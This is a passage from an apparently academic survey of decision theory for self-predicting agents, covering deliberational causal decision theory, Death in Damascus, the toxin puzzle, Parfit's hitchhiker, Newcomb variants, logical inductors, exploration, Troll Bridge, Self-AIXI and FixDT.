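Egan thinks that causal decision theorists must tell the agent to shoot and that shooting is clearly irrational. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, replies that Egan combines judgments from two times. Shooting is the better act given the agent's first beliefs. It looks foolish only after the agent takes its preference for shooting as evidence of the lesion, and by then a causal decision theorist would recommend refraining. Egan's intuition reflects only this stage of the deliberation. If the agent keeps deliberating and comes to see itself as someone who refrains, it has reason to think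 it lacks the lesion, so it should shoot after all.

Joyce applies the rule that in such cases the agent shouldn't act on either evaluation until it has used all the available evidence, including its own preferences. The agent starts out 28% likely to shoot, yet it prefers shooting. If it expects to act on its preferences, 28% is too low, and raising it also raises the probability of the lesion. The agent stops revising when the probability of the lesion reaches one half and both acts are worth 0.

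How likely the agent then is to shoot depends on what it thinks its growing inclination is evidence of. It might hold fixed the probability that it has the lesion given each act, which is 0.75 if it shoots and 0.125 if it doesn't. If the overall probability of the lesion is one half, it must then be 60% likely to shoot. In effect, it reasons that it is more inclined to shoot than most people, whether or not it has the lesion. Or it might hold fixed the rates at which people shoot, which are 70% with the lesion and 10% without it. It is then 40% likely to shoot, the average of the two rates. This agent reasons that it is like most people, so a strong urge to shoot probably means that it has the lesion. Joyce prefers the second approach but admits that he has no principled argument against the first. The same growing intention therefore leads the first agent towards shooting and the second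 towards refraining, because they disagree about where their intentions come from.

### An intention that defeats itself

Death in Damascus comes from the 1978 paper in which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced causal decision theory. In their story, a man flees from Damascus to Aleppo and finds Death waiting for him there. Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book names the city he is in.

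Suppose survival is worth 100 and death 0, and the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. If he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that the book says Aleppo is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Going there gives him an 18% chance of survival, while staying in Damascus seems to give him 82%, so his intention to leave gives him a reason to stay. If he then became 90% sure of staying, the numbers would be reversed and he would want to leave.

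Brian Skyrms proposed a model of deliberation in which the agent changes its mind more gradually. The agent calculates the average value of its acts, weighted by how likely it is to perform each one. It then becomes more confident that it will perform any act that looks better than this average, and less confident that it will perform any act that looks worse. In one version of the rule, it multiplies each act's probability by the act's value and divides by the average. The man's average at the start is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 82 = 24.4, so his new probability of going to Aleppo is 0.9 × 18/24.4, or about 66%. He then re-estimates where Death is likely to be.

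| Round | Probability he goes to Aleppo | Probability the book says Aleppo | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 82% | 18 | 82 |
| 1 | 66% | 63% | 37 | 63 |
| 2 | 54% | 53% | 47 | 53 |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 49 | 51 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |

With these numbers, he moves steadily towards an even split, where neither city looks better and he has no further reason to change his mind. Armendt explains that an agent that revises in larger steps may overshoot and swing between the two cities, but it will still settle if its revisions become small enough over time.

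Deliberational theorists disagree about whether he has to reach this point before he acts. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent is in equilibrium from the start, and that acting in this state amounts to choosing each city with probability one half. Joyce requires the agent to keep deliberating while it can still get relevant information for free, and then allows it to pick either city. Armendt thinks both conditions are unnecessary because thinking takes time, and an agent that has to stop early acts rationally if it does what looks best at that moment. Armendt also thinks that in practice all three views support the advice to "just pick", since anyone who recognizes the problem can see that deliberation will end in a tie.

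### What an undecided agent leaves out

At the even split, the man's state of mind no longer indicates where he will go. Joyce accepts this and thinks that, in equilibrium, the probabilities measure the strength of an agent's motives and are no longer simple predictions. The man may believe that people with his motives go to Aleppo half the time without believing that his own chance of going is one half.

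The book, however, is still right 90% of the time, so whoever compiled it must know something about how the man will break the tie. Schwarz uses this to object to Skyrms's model, in which an undecided agent regards its act as a matter of chance, with odds that match its inclinations. Schwarz argues that this view of the act is implausible once someone can predict the outcome. The man expects a 50% chance of survival in either city, but nine out of ten people in his position die.

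A variant in *Dicing with death* shows how much the man loses by this mistake. For a small fee, he can let a coin decide, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. If the fee is worth 1, the coin is worth 49. At the even split, he values each city at 50, so he declines the coin. People who choose for themselves average 10. *Dicing with death* replies that the objection ignores how the man's inclinations change as he deliberates. In the model above, though, he still declines the coin, because his values for the two cities always add up to 100, so at every stage at least one city seems worth 50 or more.

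Yudkowsky and Soares add a $1,000 cost to fleeing and let Death predict perfectly. They think the agent should obviously stay and save the money, since it will meet Death wherever it goes. Their causal agent, Carl, wants to go to Aleppo whenever he expects to stay, as if Death could predict everything about him except his final decision. Gradual deliberation doesn't solve this problem. If Carl values survival at $1,000,000 and x is his probability of fleeing, he settles where 1,000,000 × (1 − x) − 1,000 = 1,000,000x. That gives x = 49.95%, so he pays $1,000 almost half the time and dies whether or not he flees.

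Some critics question whether stability should matter at all. Rabinowicz once thought an option's stability gave agents some reason to choose it, but later concluded that it gives them none. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) describes a version of Death in Damascus in which the rational option isn't ratifiable. *Back to ratificationism?* points out that some problems have several equilibria, and an agent may settle in a bad one because of where it started. It also asks why discovering one's own inclination should change one's beliefs in exactly the way Skyrms's model requires. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, raise the more general problem that agents are unreliable about what they believe and want. An agent that misreads its own inclinations will also be wrong about what those inclinations are evidence of.

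One defense of the deliberational approach is that an agent that knows its own mind well may learn nothing more from its act. Ellery Eells argued that whatever makes a rational agent's act correlate with the state of the world has to work through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows those gets no further evidence about that state by acting. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, develops this idea with a model of deliberation and finds that evidential and causal theorists still disagree only when the agent expects not to be fully effective. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) replies that Huttegger's reconciliation needs further assumptions in Death in Damascus, and that these are open to question. The accuracy of Death's appointment book is one reason to doubt that the reconciliation works there. If the book's predictions remain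 90% accurate among people whose intentions are evenly divided between the two cities, the act carries information that the state of mind they can observe doesn't.

### Paying for an intention

In these cases the agent's intention is evidence about something else it cares about. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers an agent $1 million if, at midnight tonight, it intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make the agent painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether the agent has the intention, and if it does, the money will be in the agent's account by ten tomorrow morning. The agent can then change its mind about drinking the toxin and still keep the money.

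The million is harder to win than it first appears. Tomorrow afternoon the agent will already know whether it has the money, and drinking the toxin will only make it ill. If it knows this at midnight and plans to pour the toxin away, it doesn't intend to drink it. The contract rules out workarounds such as hiring someone to kill the agent if it doesn't drink, paying a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the facts. Firmly repeating "I will drink that toxin" doesn't create the intention.

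Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The agent has a million reasons to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so it can't simply form the intention. Reasons for action constrain what people can intend, he argues, just as evidence keeps them from believing whatever they like. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

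If Kavka is right, an agent's intentions are good evidence of what it will do, even though it is free to change its mind. An agent that foresees a good reason to back out can't form the intention in the first place, so it will act on the intentions it does form unless something happens that it didn't foresee.

The puzzle arises even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector that judges whether the agent is telling the truth about its intention, and cites estimates that current methods correctly identify both true and false statements about 70–80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, an agent that intends to drink and says so can expect $750,000, while one that falsely claims the intention can expect $250,000. Having the intention is still worth $500,000 more than faking it, but an agent that can't form it now has a 25% chance of getting the money by lying.

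### Paying for the act

In the thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveler dying in the desert. He will take her to town only if he foresees that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and he is very good at predicting this. Once in town, she is safe and he can't make her pay. If she would keep the money, he foresees this and leaves her in the desert.

The traveler faces the same temptation as Kavka's agent, because each already has the benefit when the time comes to act, and acting brings nothing more. But the billionaire pays if the agent intends at midnight to drink the toxin, while the driver rescues the traveler only if he predicts that she will pay in town. If she sincerely intended to pay but would later change her mind unexpectedly, a driver who foresaw this would leave her behind, whereas the billionaire would still pay an agent who changed his mind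 after midnight. A driver who could tell only whether she was sincere would rescue her, and her problem would then be the same as the toxin puzzle.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) discusses a similar case of two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen next week and the second farmer's a week later, and both do better if they help each other. The second farmer will help with the earlier harvest only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by helping after his own harvest. He is also a poor liar, so he needs to give a sincere assurance, and he can't sincerely promise to do what he expects to have good reason not to do.

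Gauthier thinks the farmer should evaluate whole courses of action. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be best for him, and it could happen, but he can't choose the two together. Of the courses he can choose, giving the assurance and keeping it is the best. An objector might say that this gives him enough reason to give the assurance now, but that the burden of helping will outweigh that reason later. Gauthier replies that if the farmer foresees this, he can't give the assurance sincerely now. By the same reasoning, the agent in the toxin case should drink the toxin, since the best course the agent can choose is to intend to drink and then drink, which brings a million dollars and a day of illness.

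Gauthier's argument establishes that the farmer must expect to have sufficient reason to help. It is less clear that he will have such a reason after his own harvest, because he will already have received all the benefits of that course of action. Gauthier concedes that an agent's perspective changes over time, so no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make the agent's life go best. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes Gauthier's answer to the puzzle and critically examines Kavka's conclusions.

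Bratman takes a position between the two. His *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* starts from the observation that people settle on partial plans and fill them in later. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects two simple views of when to keep to such a plan, which he calls resolution and sophistication. Under resolution, an agent carries out a plan that it was right to adopt, which gives it too little freedom to respond when its evaluation of the options changes. Under sophistication, the agent follows its current evaluation, which leaves no room for resisting temptation.

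Bratman proposes instead that an agent should keep to a plan, despite a current preference for abandoning it, if at the end it would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having given up. Someone who planned to stop after one glass of wine may want a second, but she should stick to the plan because she would regret the second glass the next morning. In the toxin case, the agent won't regret having poured the toxin away, since the million is already in the bank. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that it shouldn't drink, and if it can foresee this, it can't rationally intend to. By the same test, the traveler who reaches town won't regret keeping her $1,000, so if the driver can foresee this, he won't take her there.

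One could also change what the agent wants. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that a causal agent with the right concerns, such as pride or care for others, can resist blackmail or cooperate with a copy of itself. A traveler who minded breaking her word more than losing $1,000 would pay and be safe. Most people would probably get out of the desert this way, but this doesn't settle what an agent should do if it cares only about the money and its life.

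### What the predictor responds to

Newcomb's problem can show how much it matters whether an agent does what it intends. Suppose an agent intends to take one box, but with probability r it later revises this plan and takes both.

If the predictor foresees the final act, she fills the opaque box only when the agent won't revise its plan. The agent then gets $1,000 if it revises, which has probability r, and $1,000,000 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1,000,000 − 999,000r dollars. If she reads only the intention, she always fills the box. The agent then gets $1,000,000 if it keeps to its plan and $1,001,000 if it revises, so its expected payoff is 1,000,000 + 1,000r dollars.

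| Probability of revising, r | Predictor foresees the act | Predictor reads only the intention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | $900,100 | $1,000,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $1,000,500 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Kavka's agent hoped for the bottom right figure, $1,001,000, but his argument shows why it can't simply plan to get it. An agent that plans to revise with certainty is already planning to take both boxes. If the predictor reads its real intention, she sees this and leaves the box empty. The agent can get the $1,001,000 only if what she reads doesn't include its change of mind. That could happen if the agent didn't expect to revise, or if she read something less than an intention, such as a note it had written.

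A predictor might also know r without knowing whether the agent will revise this time. Suppose she fills the box if one-boxing is the more likely outcome, so she responds to the agent's tendency to revise rather than to the intention or the act. The agent then expects 1,000,000 + 1,000r dollars if r is below one half, but only 1,000r dollars if r is above one half, because the box is empty. The best r is therefore just under one half, which yields almost $1,000,500.

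Whether an updateless agent should allow revision depends on which fact about the agent the predictor responds to. If she responds to the final act, the agent should choose a policy of taking one box without revising. It should likewise pay the driver in town. If Kavka's scanner detects a real disposition to drink, an agent with a policy of drinking gets a million dollars and a day of illness, while one with a policy of pouring the toxin away gets nothing. An updateless agent that is capable of having the first policy therefore drinks, which also follows from Gauthier's reasoning. If the scanner detects only a passing mental state that doesn't depend on what the agent will do, the best policy is to produce that state and not drink the toxin.

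The agent may not know which kind of predictor it faces. Suppose it assigns probability s to the predictor reading only its intention and missing any later revision, and probability 1 − s to the predictor foreseeing the act. Weighting the two formulas by these probabilities gives an expected payoff of 1,000,000 + (1,000,000s − 999,000)r dollars. The agent therefore does best with r = 0 unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the predictor won't see a later change of mind (s > 0.999).

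## What changes when self-predictions are probabilities?

An agent that gives itself a 10% chance of revising its plan has predicted itself without proving anything. In the 5-and-10 problem, proof-searching agents' spurious counterfactuals came from a proof that they wouldn't take the ten, which contradicts the supposition that they take it. The prediction "I probably won't take the ten" doesn't contradict that supposition, but a similar problem appears when the agent is nearly sure of what it will do.

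An evidential agent values an action by its expected utility conditional on taking it. To value action a, the agent considers only the possibilities in which it takes a, and divides the probability of each by P(A=a), its total probability of taking a. It then averages the utilities, using the results as weights. If P(A=a) is zero, the action's value is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. If P(A=a) is tiny but not zero, the value is defined, but the agent's other beliefs hardly constrain it.

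Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it will take the five, which leaves a one-in-a-million probability that it takes the ten. If it assigns nine tenths of that millionth to possibilities where the ten turns out to be worthless and the rest to possibilities where the ten pays $10, the ten has a conditional value of $1, and the agent takes the five. Assigning the whole millionth to possibilities where the ten pays $10 would raise its conditional value to $10 but raise the agent's overall expectation by less than a thousandth of a cent. The agent won't learn of its mistake from experience either, because it keeps taking the five.

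In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their world. They avoid the division by zero by assuming "a grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. One hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. Every action then has a value, but the value may be wrong. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. On one, it always takes the five and each bill is worth its face value. On the other, its actions and payoffs are both random. When the agent supposes that it takes the ten, it rules out the first hypothesis and values the ten using only the random one.

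### A bet that never pays out

Logical inductors have the same problem, although they are designed to learn from their mistakes. A logical inductor works like a betting market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are programs, and a separate process keeps proving statements and paying out on the bets. Traders that bet well grow richer and so have more influence on prices. If the prices contained a lasting error that a trader could exploit at limited risk, that trader would grow rich and its bets would remove the error.

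Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes an error that no trader can exploit. An agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly. Each time, it compares the market's estimates of expected utility conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. One trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition is false.

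A trader can build such a contract from ordinary shares. Suppose it wants to bet, at a price of 90 cents, that the ten is worthless if the agent takes it. It buys one share in "the agent takes the ten and gets nothing" and sells 0.9 of a share in "the agent takes the ten". If the market already puts the conditional probability at 90%, the two trades cancel out and cost nothing. There are then three possible results:

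- The agent takes the ten and gets nothing, so the trader gains 10 cents.
- The agent takes the ten and gets $10, so the trader loses 90 cents.
- The agent takes the five, so both shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

The rich trader uses its money to keep the ten's predicted payoff below $5, and it bets accurately that the five pays $5. The agent therefore takes the five, every bet about the ten is refunded, and the trader has all its money for the next round. Other traders may bet correctly that the ten pays $10, but their bets are refunded too, so they never earn enough to outbid the rich trader.

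A reader asked whether such a rich trader was a fair test. One reply was that researchers often look at the worst case because it is hard to work out exactly how these markets develop. Another was that the 5-and-10 problem itself has an easy solution. If the market respects simple logic and gives probability 1 to every statement that has a proof, it will value the ten correctly, since "if A()=10 then U()=10" follows from the code of U. The difficulty remains when the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalize from experience.

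The same reader suggested adding traders that bet on every action, so that the market never gives any action too low a probability. This wouldn't cost the rich trader anything, because its contracts lapse unless the agent takes the ten. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant argues that uncertainty alone would make things worse, because an agent that never takes the ten has no justification for thinking that it might.

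### Taking every action now and then

Exploration gives the agent that justification. An exploring agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever its reasoning recommends. When it takes the ten by exploring, the contracts pay out and the rich trader loses 90 cents on each one. Garrabrant concludes that such an agent learns to take the ten in all but at most a fraction ε of cases.

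Abram Demski, in *Troll Bridge* (2019), regards exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it proves it won't take. He connects the two by a series of small changes. An agent could take any action that it gives probability zero of taking, which amounts to the chicken rule when the agent gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can refute. It could also take any action whose probability falls below ε. Exploration replaces this last rule with an outside source of randomness. The chicken rule ensures that the agent can reason consistently about each action, and exploration that it has some experience of each.

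In a sound system, no proof ever triggers the chicken rule, but an exploring agent does take bad actions. At ε = 1%, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes about ten of them at random. Garrabrant points out that some of these will be irreversible, such as the agent shutting itself off.

Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores but can simulate worlds in which its random numbers came out differently, and learns from its simulated selves. This works only if the environment doesn't also learn from those other worlds. Otherwise it might reward or punish the agent in one world for what the agent does in another. Garrabrant also thinks that a true source of randomness turns the agent into a causal decision theorist. When a random number picks the action, the agent sees what happens as if someone had changed the action from outside.

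### When an explored action misleads

For that reason, exploration can mislead the agent in Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the opaque box, but not what the agent will do on a given occasion, and fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box then yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. The agent's overall average is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

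| How often the agent takes one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

An agent that usually takes one box notices that it gets 5 more whenever it explores and takes both. It switches, and the predictor starts leaving that box empty. If the agent now explores by taking one box, it gets almost nothing, so it sees no reason to go back. Each comparison is accurate, since taking both yields 5 more at any given p. But the agent never compares the first row of the table with the last, and it gets 4.9 less per round after switching.

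If the predictor could foresee the agent's random choices, randomly taking one box would yield 10 and randomly taking both would yield 5, so the agent would learn to take one. The predictor in Garrabrant's version can't foresee them, because she has exactly the same information as the agent. He describes a similar failure in the prisoner's dilemma, against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. The agent may start by cooperating, but its random defections don't affect the opponent's predictions, so they give it a better result and it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this.

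Bell and colleagues compare this with testing a self-driving car that randomly chooses between careful and aggressive driving each day. Other drivers don't know which style to expect, so careful driving may look clearly better. Once other drivers know these cars are always careful, they may cut in more often, making journeys longer and careful driving less safe than it was in the test.

Sometimes the agent never stops switching. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices match. Garrabrant imagines an opponent that knows the agent's probabilities but not its choice. The opponent plays heads if the agent's probability of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that plays tails 99% of the time and explores heads the other 1% will find that heads always wins. If it switches to playing heads 99% of the time, it will find that tails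 always wins. It loses 99% of its games either way, although it could win half of them by tossing a fair coin.

### What a reinforcement learner can settle on

A value-based reinforcement learner estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues study such learners in Newcomb-like environments, where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Here the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action that the agent draws from it corresponds to the act. The theorem assumes that the learner's chance of taking an action with nearly the highest estimate approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles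 down.

If the learner settled on a policy that used an inferior action, its estimates would eventually show that another action was better, and it would move away from the policy. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on taking only one. It either settles on taking both and gets 5 per round, or never settles.

A learner that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies, because its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The theorem therefore requires only that those actions be equally good. A policy of always taking one box meets this condition because it uses a single action. So the exploration that helps an agent in the 5-and-10 problem can prevent it from getting the better outcome in Newcomb's problem.

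A ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in the policy make only small changes in the rewards, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that takes its top-rated action except when it explores never splits its choices evenly, so it can't settle. Learners whose choice probabilities rise smoothly with their estimates can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated such learners in an uneven version of the problem, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But in another problem, with three actions, even these learners almost surely never settle. Its only ratifiable policy is an even split, and learning pushes an agent that is near that split away from it.

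These results depend on a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities. If the predictor instead predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task, and a learner finds that taking one box pays more. A learner could also assign values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners usually found the best of the policies they considered. Choosing among whole policies is close to what an updateless agent does, although a learner has to try a policy for long enough to see how others respond to it.

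### The troll under the bridge

The chicken rule and exploration can both fail in another way if the agent reasons logically about itself. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can stay where it is, for a utility of 0, or try to cross a bridge, for a utility of 10 if it crosses safely. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Demski credits all the results in his post on the problem to Sam Eisenstat.

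In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability zero to everything it can refute, and it follows three rules:

- If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is zero, it stays.
- Otherwise it does whatever has the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule, a form of the chicken rule. The agent can then reason as follows.

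1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross.
2. Because of the proof, I would be certain that crossing leads to −10. Staying is worth 0, so I can't have crossed because it looked better.
3. I must therefore have crossed because my probability of crossing was zero. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
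5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent in the proof is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it values crossing at −10 and stays. It would stay even if it valued the explosion at −0.000001. An agent that assigned a 1% chance to an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and cross.

A reader objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to suit the default. For example, if the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll can blow up the bridge after a tie as well.

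Exploration doesn't solve the problem either, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a bad reason, and much the same proof works if the troll punishes it. Demski adds that an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again, but he doesn't publish the derivation for this case. One reader thought that an agent with a good rule of thumb, such as a 99% chance that crossing is safe, should cross. Demski answered that such an agent still accepts proofs, so once it found this one it would become certain that crossing leads to the explosion. That is true if the proof exists, but that depends on how the agent combines proofs with experience, so the claim about logical inductors is less secure than the argument above.

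A reinforcement learner that doesn't reason logically can also fail to cross if the troll blows up the bridge whenever it explores. But it will cross if it initially expects crossing to be good. Demski sees nothing wrong with how it reacts, since the learner avoids the bridge only because crossing has gone badly.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

In an earlier version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. One reader defended the agent's refusal to cross, arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Demski agrees that the refusal makes sense, because the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the agent's certainty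 that the bridge would explode, since the agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept this consequence and say that the agent does control whether arithmetic is consistent.

Another reader argued that the agent is right about itself, because if an agent with this code crosses, its logic must be inconsistent. Anyone who saw it step onto the bridge, the reader said, should therefore expect an explosion. A third reader replied that an onlooker should draw this inference but the agent should not, because it should consider only what crossing would cause.

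Demski illustrates the mistake with chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she shouldn't try. He later conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of more foolish moves to come. But he thinks this can't justify rejecting a move that looks foolish only because of the expected blunders.

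His criticism is strongest against the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk. The proof is valid, so this agent would cross only for a bad reason. But an agent that crossed because the odds were good would get 10. The fault is therefore in the decision rule, which makes the agent refuse to cross because it has concluded that it would cross only for a bad reason.

What should replace the rule is less clear. Without the chicken rule, the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem return, and Demski considers those much more common. A reader suggested that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, while an agent needs some time before its beliefs are worth acting on. He prefers an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to, so that many safe crossings could make it confident that another would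 be safe. Its expectations could then conflict with what follows logically from its code, which he accepts so that the agent can cross.

Probabilities do remove one other obstacle, which comes from Löb's theorem. An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting its future self, because it can't prove that its reasoning is sound. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason probabilistically don't face this obstacle. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility, including several updateless ones, keep their properties over time.

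### Misjudging one's own next moves

An agent can also go wrong by misjudging what it will do after its current action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn to predict what other agents do. Such a model can be turned into an agent by having it predict what a successful agent would do next and then taking that action.

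In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of later choices, and any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. They have a 1/4 chance of winning if they start with a diamond, since they must then choose two more, and a 1/2 chance if they start with a heart. Only one in three winners therefore started with a diamond, so the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time.

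Yet if the model starts with a diamond, it always wins, because every successful player who started that way went on to choose two more diamonds. It avoids the best opening because it treats its first move as evidence that a random player will make the remaining moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. An agent makes the opposite mistake when it relies on a plan it won't follow.

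Retraining the model on its own successful games corrects the error. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. The chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, then to 5/6 and 9/10. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the original model gives every action some probability. In an experiment with noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. The measured incoherence in those games fell after the first round and rose after the second. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the long run.

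*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) makes self-prediction part of an agent's design. The paper starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, favors simpler ones, and plans its whole future. The paper's version, Self-AIXI, replaces the planning with beliefs about which policy it is following. It uses these beliefs to predict its later actions, then chooses the current action that is best if the predictions are right. Each choice is at least as good as the behavior it predicted. As Self-AIXI observes its own choices, it learns to predict the improvements too.

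Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI on average, under certain conditions. One is that the policies Self-AIXI considers possible include its actual policy. This is hard to arrange, because adding that policy changes the agent's self-predictions, which may change its policy. Catt and colleagues left this problem open. Meulemans and colleagues solved it in 2025, and credit Wyeth and others with a similar solution at about the same time. Both solutions use a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

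Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose use a single model for both, so their own choices can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, as an evidential decision theorist would. If it gave the true world some probability at the start, its predictions become accurate for the course of events that its own behavior produces, but it can still be wrong about what would follow from an action it never takes.

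### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

The agents described so far form a self-prediction and then choose an action. In *FixDT* (2023), Demski describes a decision theory that combines the two steps. The name, which he credits to Garrabrant, is short for "fixed-point decision theory". The agent starts with a function f, where f(p) gives the probabilities that would be correct if the agent adopted the probabilities p. It must choose probabilities for which f(p) = p, so that they are still correct once it adopts them. If several sets of probabilities satisfy this condition, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

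If an agent in Newcomb's problem does whatever it predicts it will do, then predicting that it will take one box and predicting that it will take both are each self-fulfilling. Under FixDT, it should believe that it will take one box, because that prediction is more profitable. Actions no longer need separate treatment from beliefs. For example, a robot could have a motor that responds to the robot's belief about whether the motor will run, and the robot would start the motor by becoming confident that it will run.

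Some beliefs are self-defeating. For example, if a statement is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half, no probability the agent gives it is right. Demski therefore requires f to be continuous, so that f doesn't jump when the agent's probabilities change slightly. Under standard mathematical conditions, this guarantees at least one fixed point.

The agent still has to learn f, and it observes only outcomes, not probabilities. Suppose a motor's chance of running is more extreme than the robot's belief that it will run. Under one formula that a reader proposed, a 60% belief leads to a 79% chance of running, and a 79% belief leads to a 92% chance. Experience then moves the robot towards certainty, where belief and outcome agree. Under a different formula, a 90% belief leads to a 76% chance, and a 76% belief leads to a 57% chance. Certainty is still a fixed point, but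 any small doubt grows until the robot's belief reaches 50%.

Demski thinks agents may be able to learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, but probably not those that repel them. This would be a serious limitation, because an attracting fixed point can be terrible and a repelling one excellent. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs influence how many occur. If slightly more banks fail each week than it forecast, honest corrections will lead it to forecast more and more failures, even if a forecast of none would also have come true.

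The problem with untaken actions also arises here. Suppose f has a good fixed point and a bad one, and one of the agent's hypotheses always pulls probabilities halfway towards the bad one. If that hypothesis has enough weight, it can remove the good fixed point from the agent's options. At the bad fixed point, it makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis, so the agent never observes anything that counts against it. Garrabrant's rich trader kept its money in the same way. Demski suggests that a market design by Caspar Oesterheld may be the best remedy for untaken actions, but he doesn't propose a specific way to combine it with FixDT.

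## How does the computing time available change the right choice?

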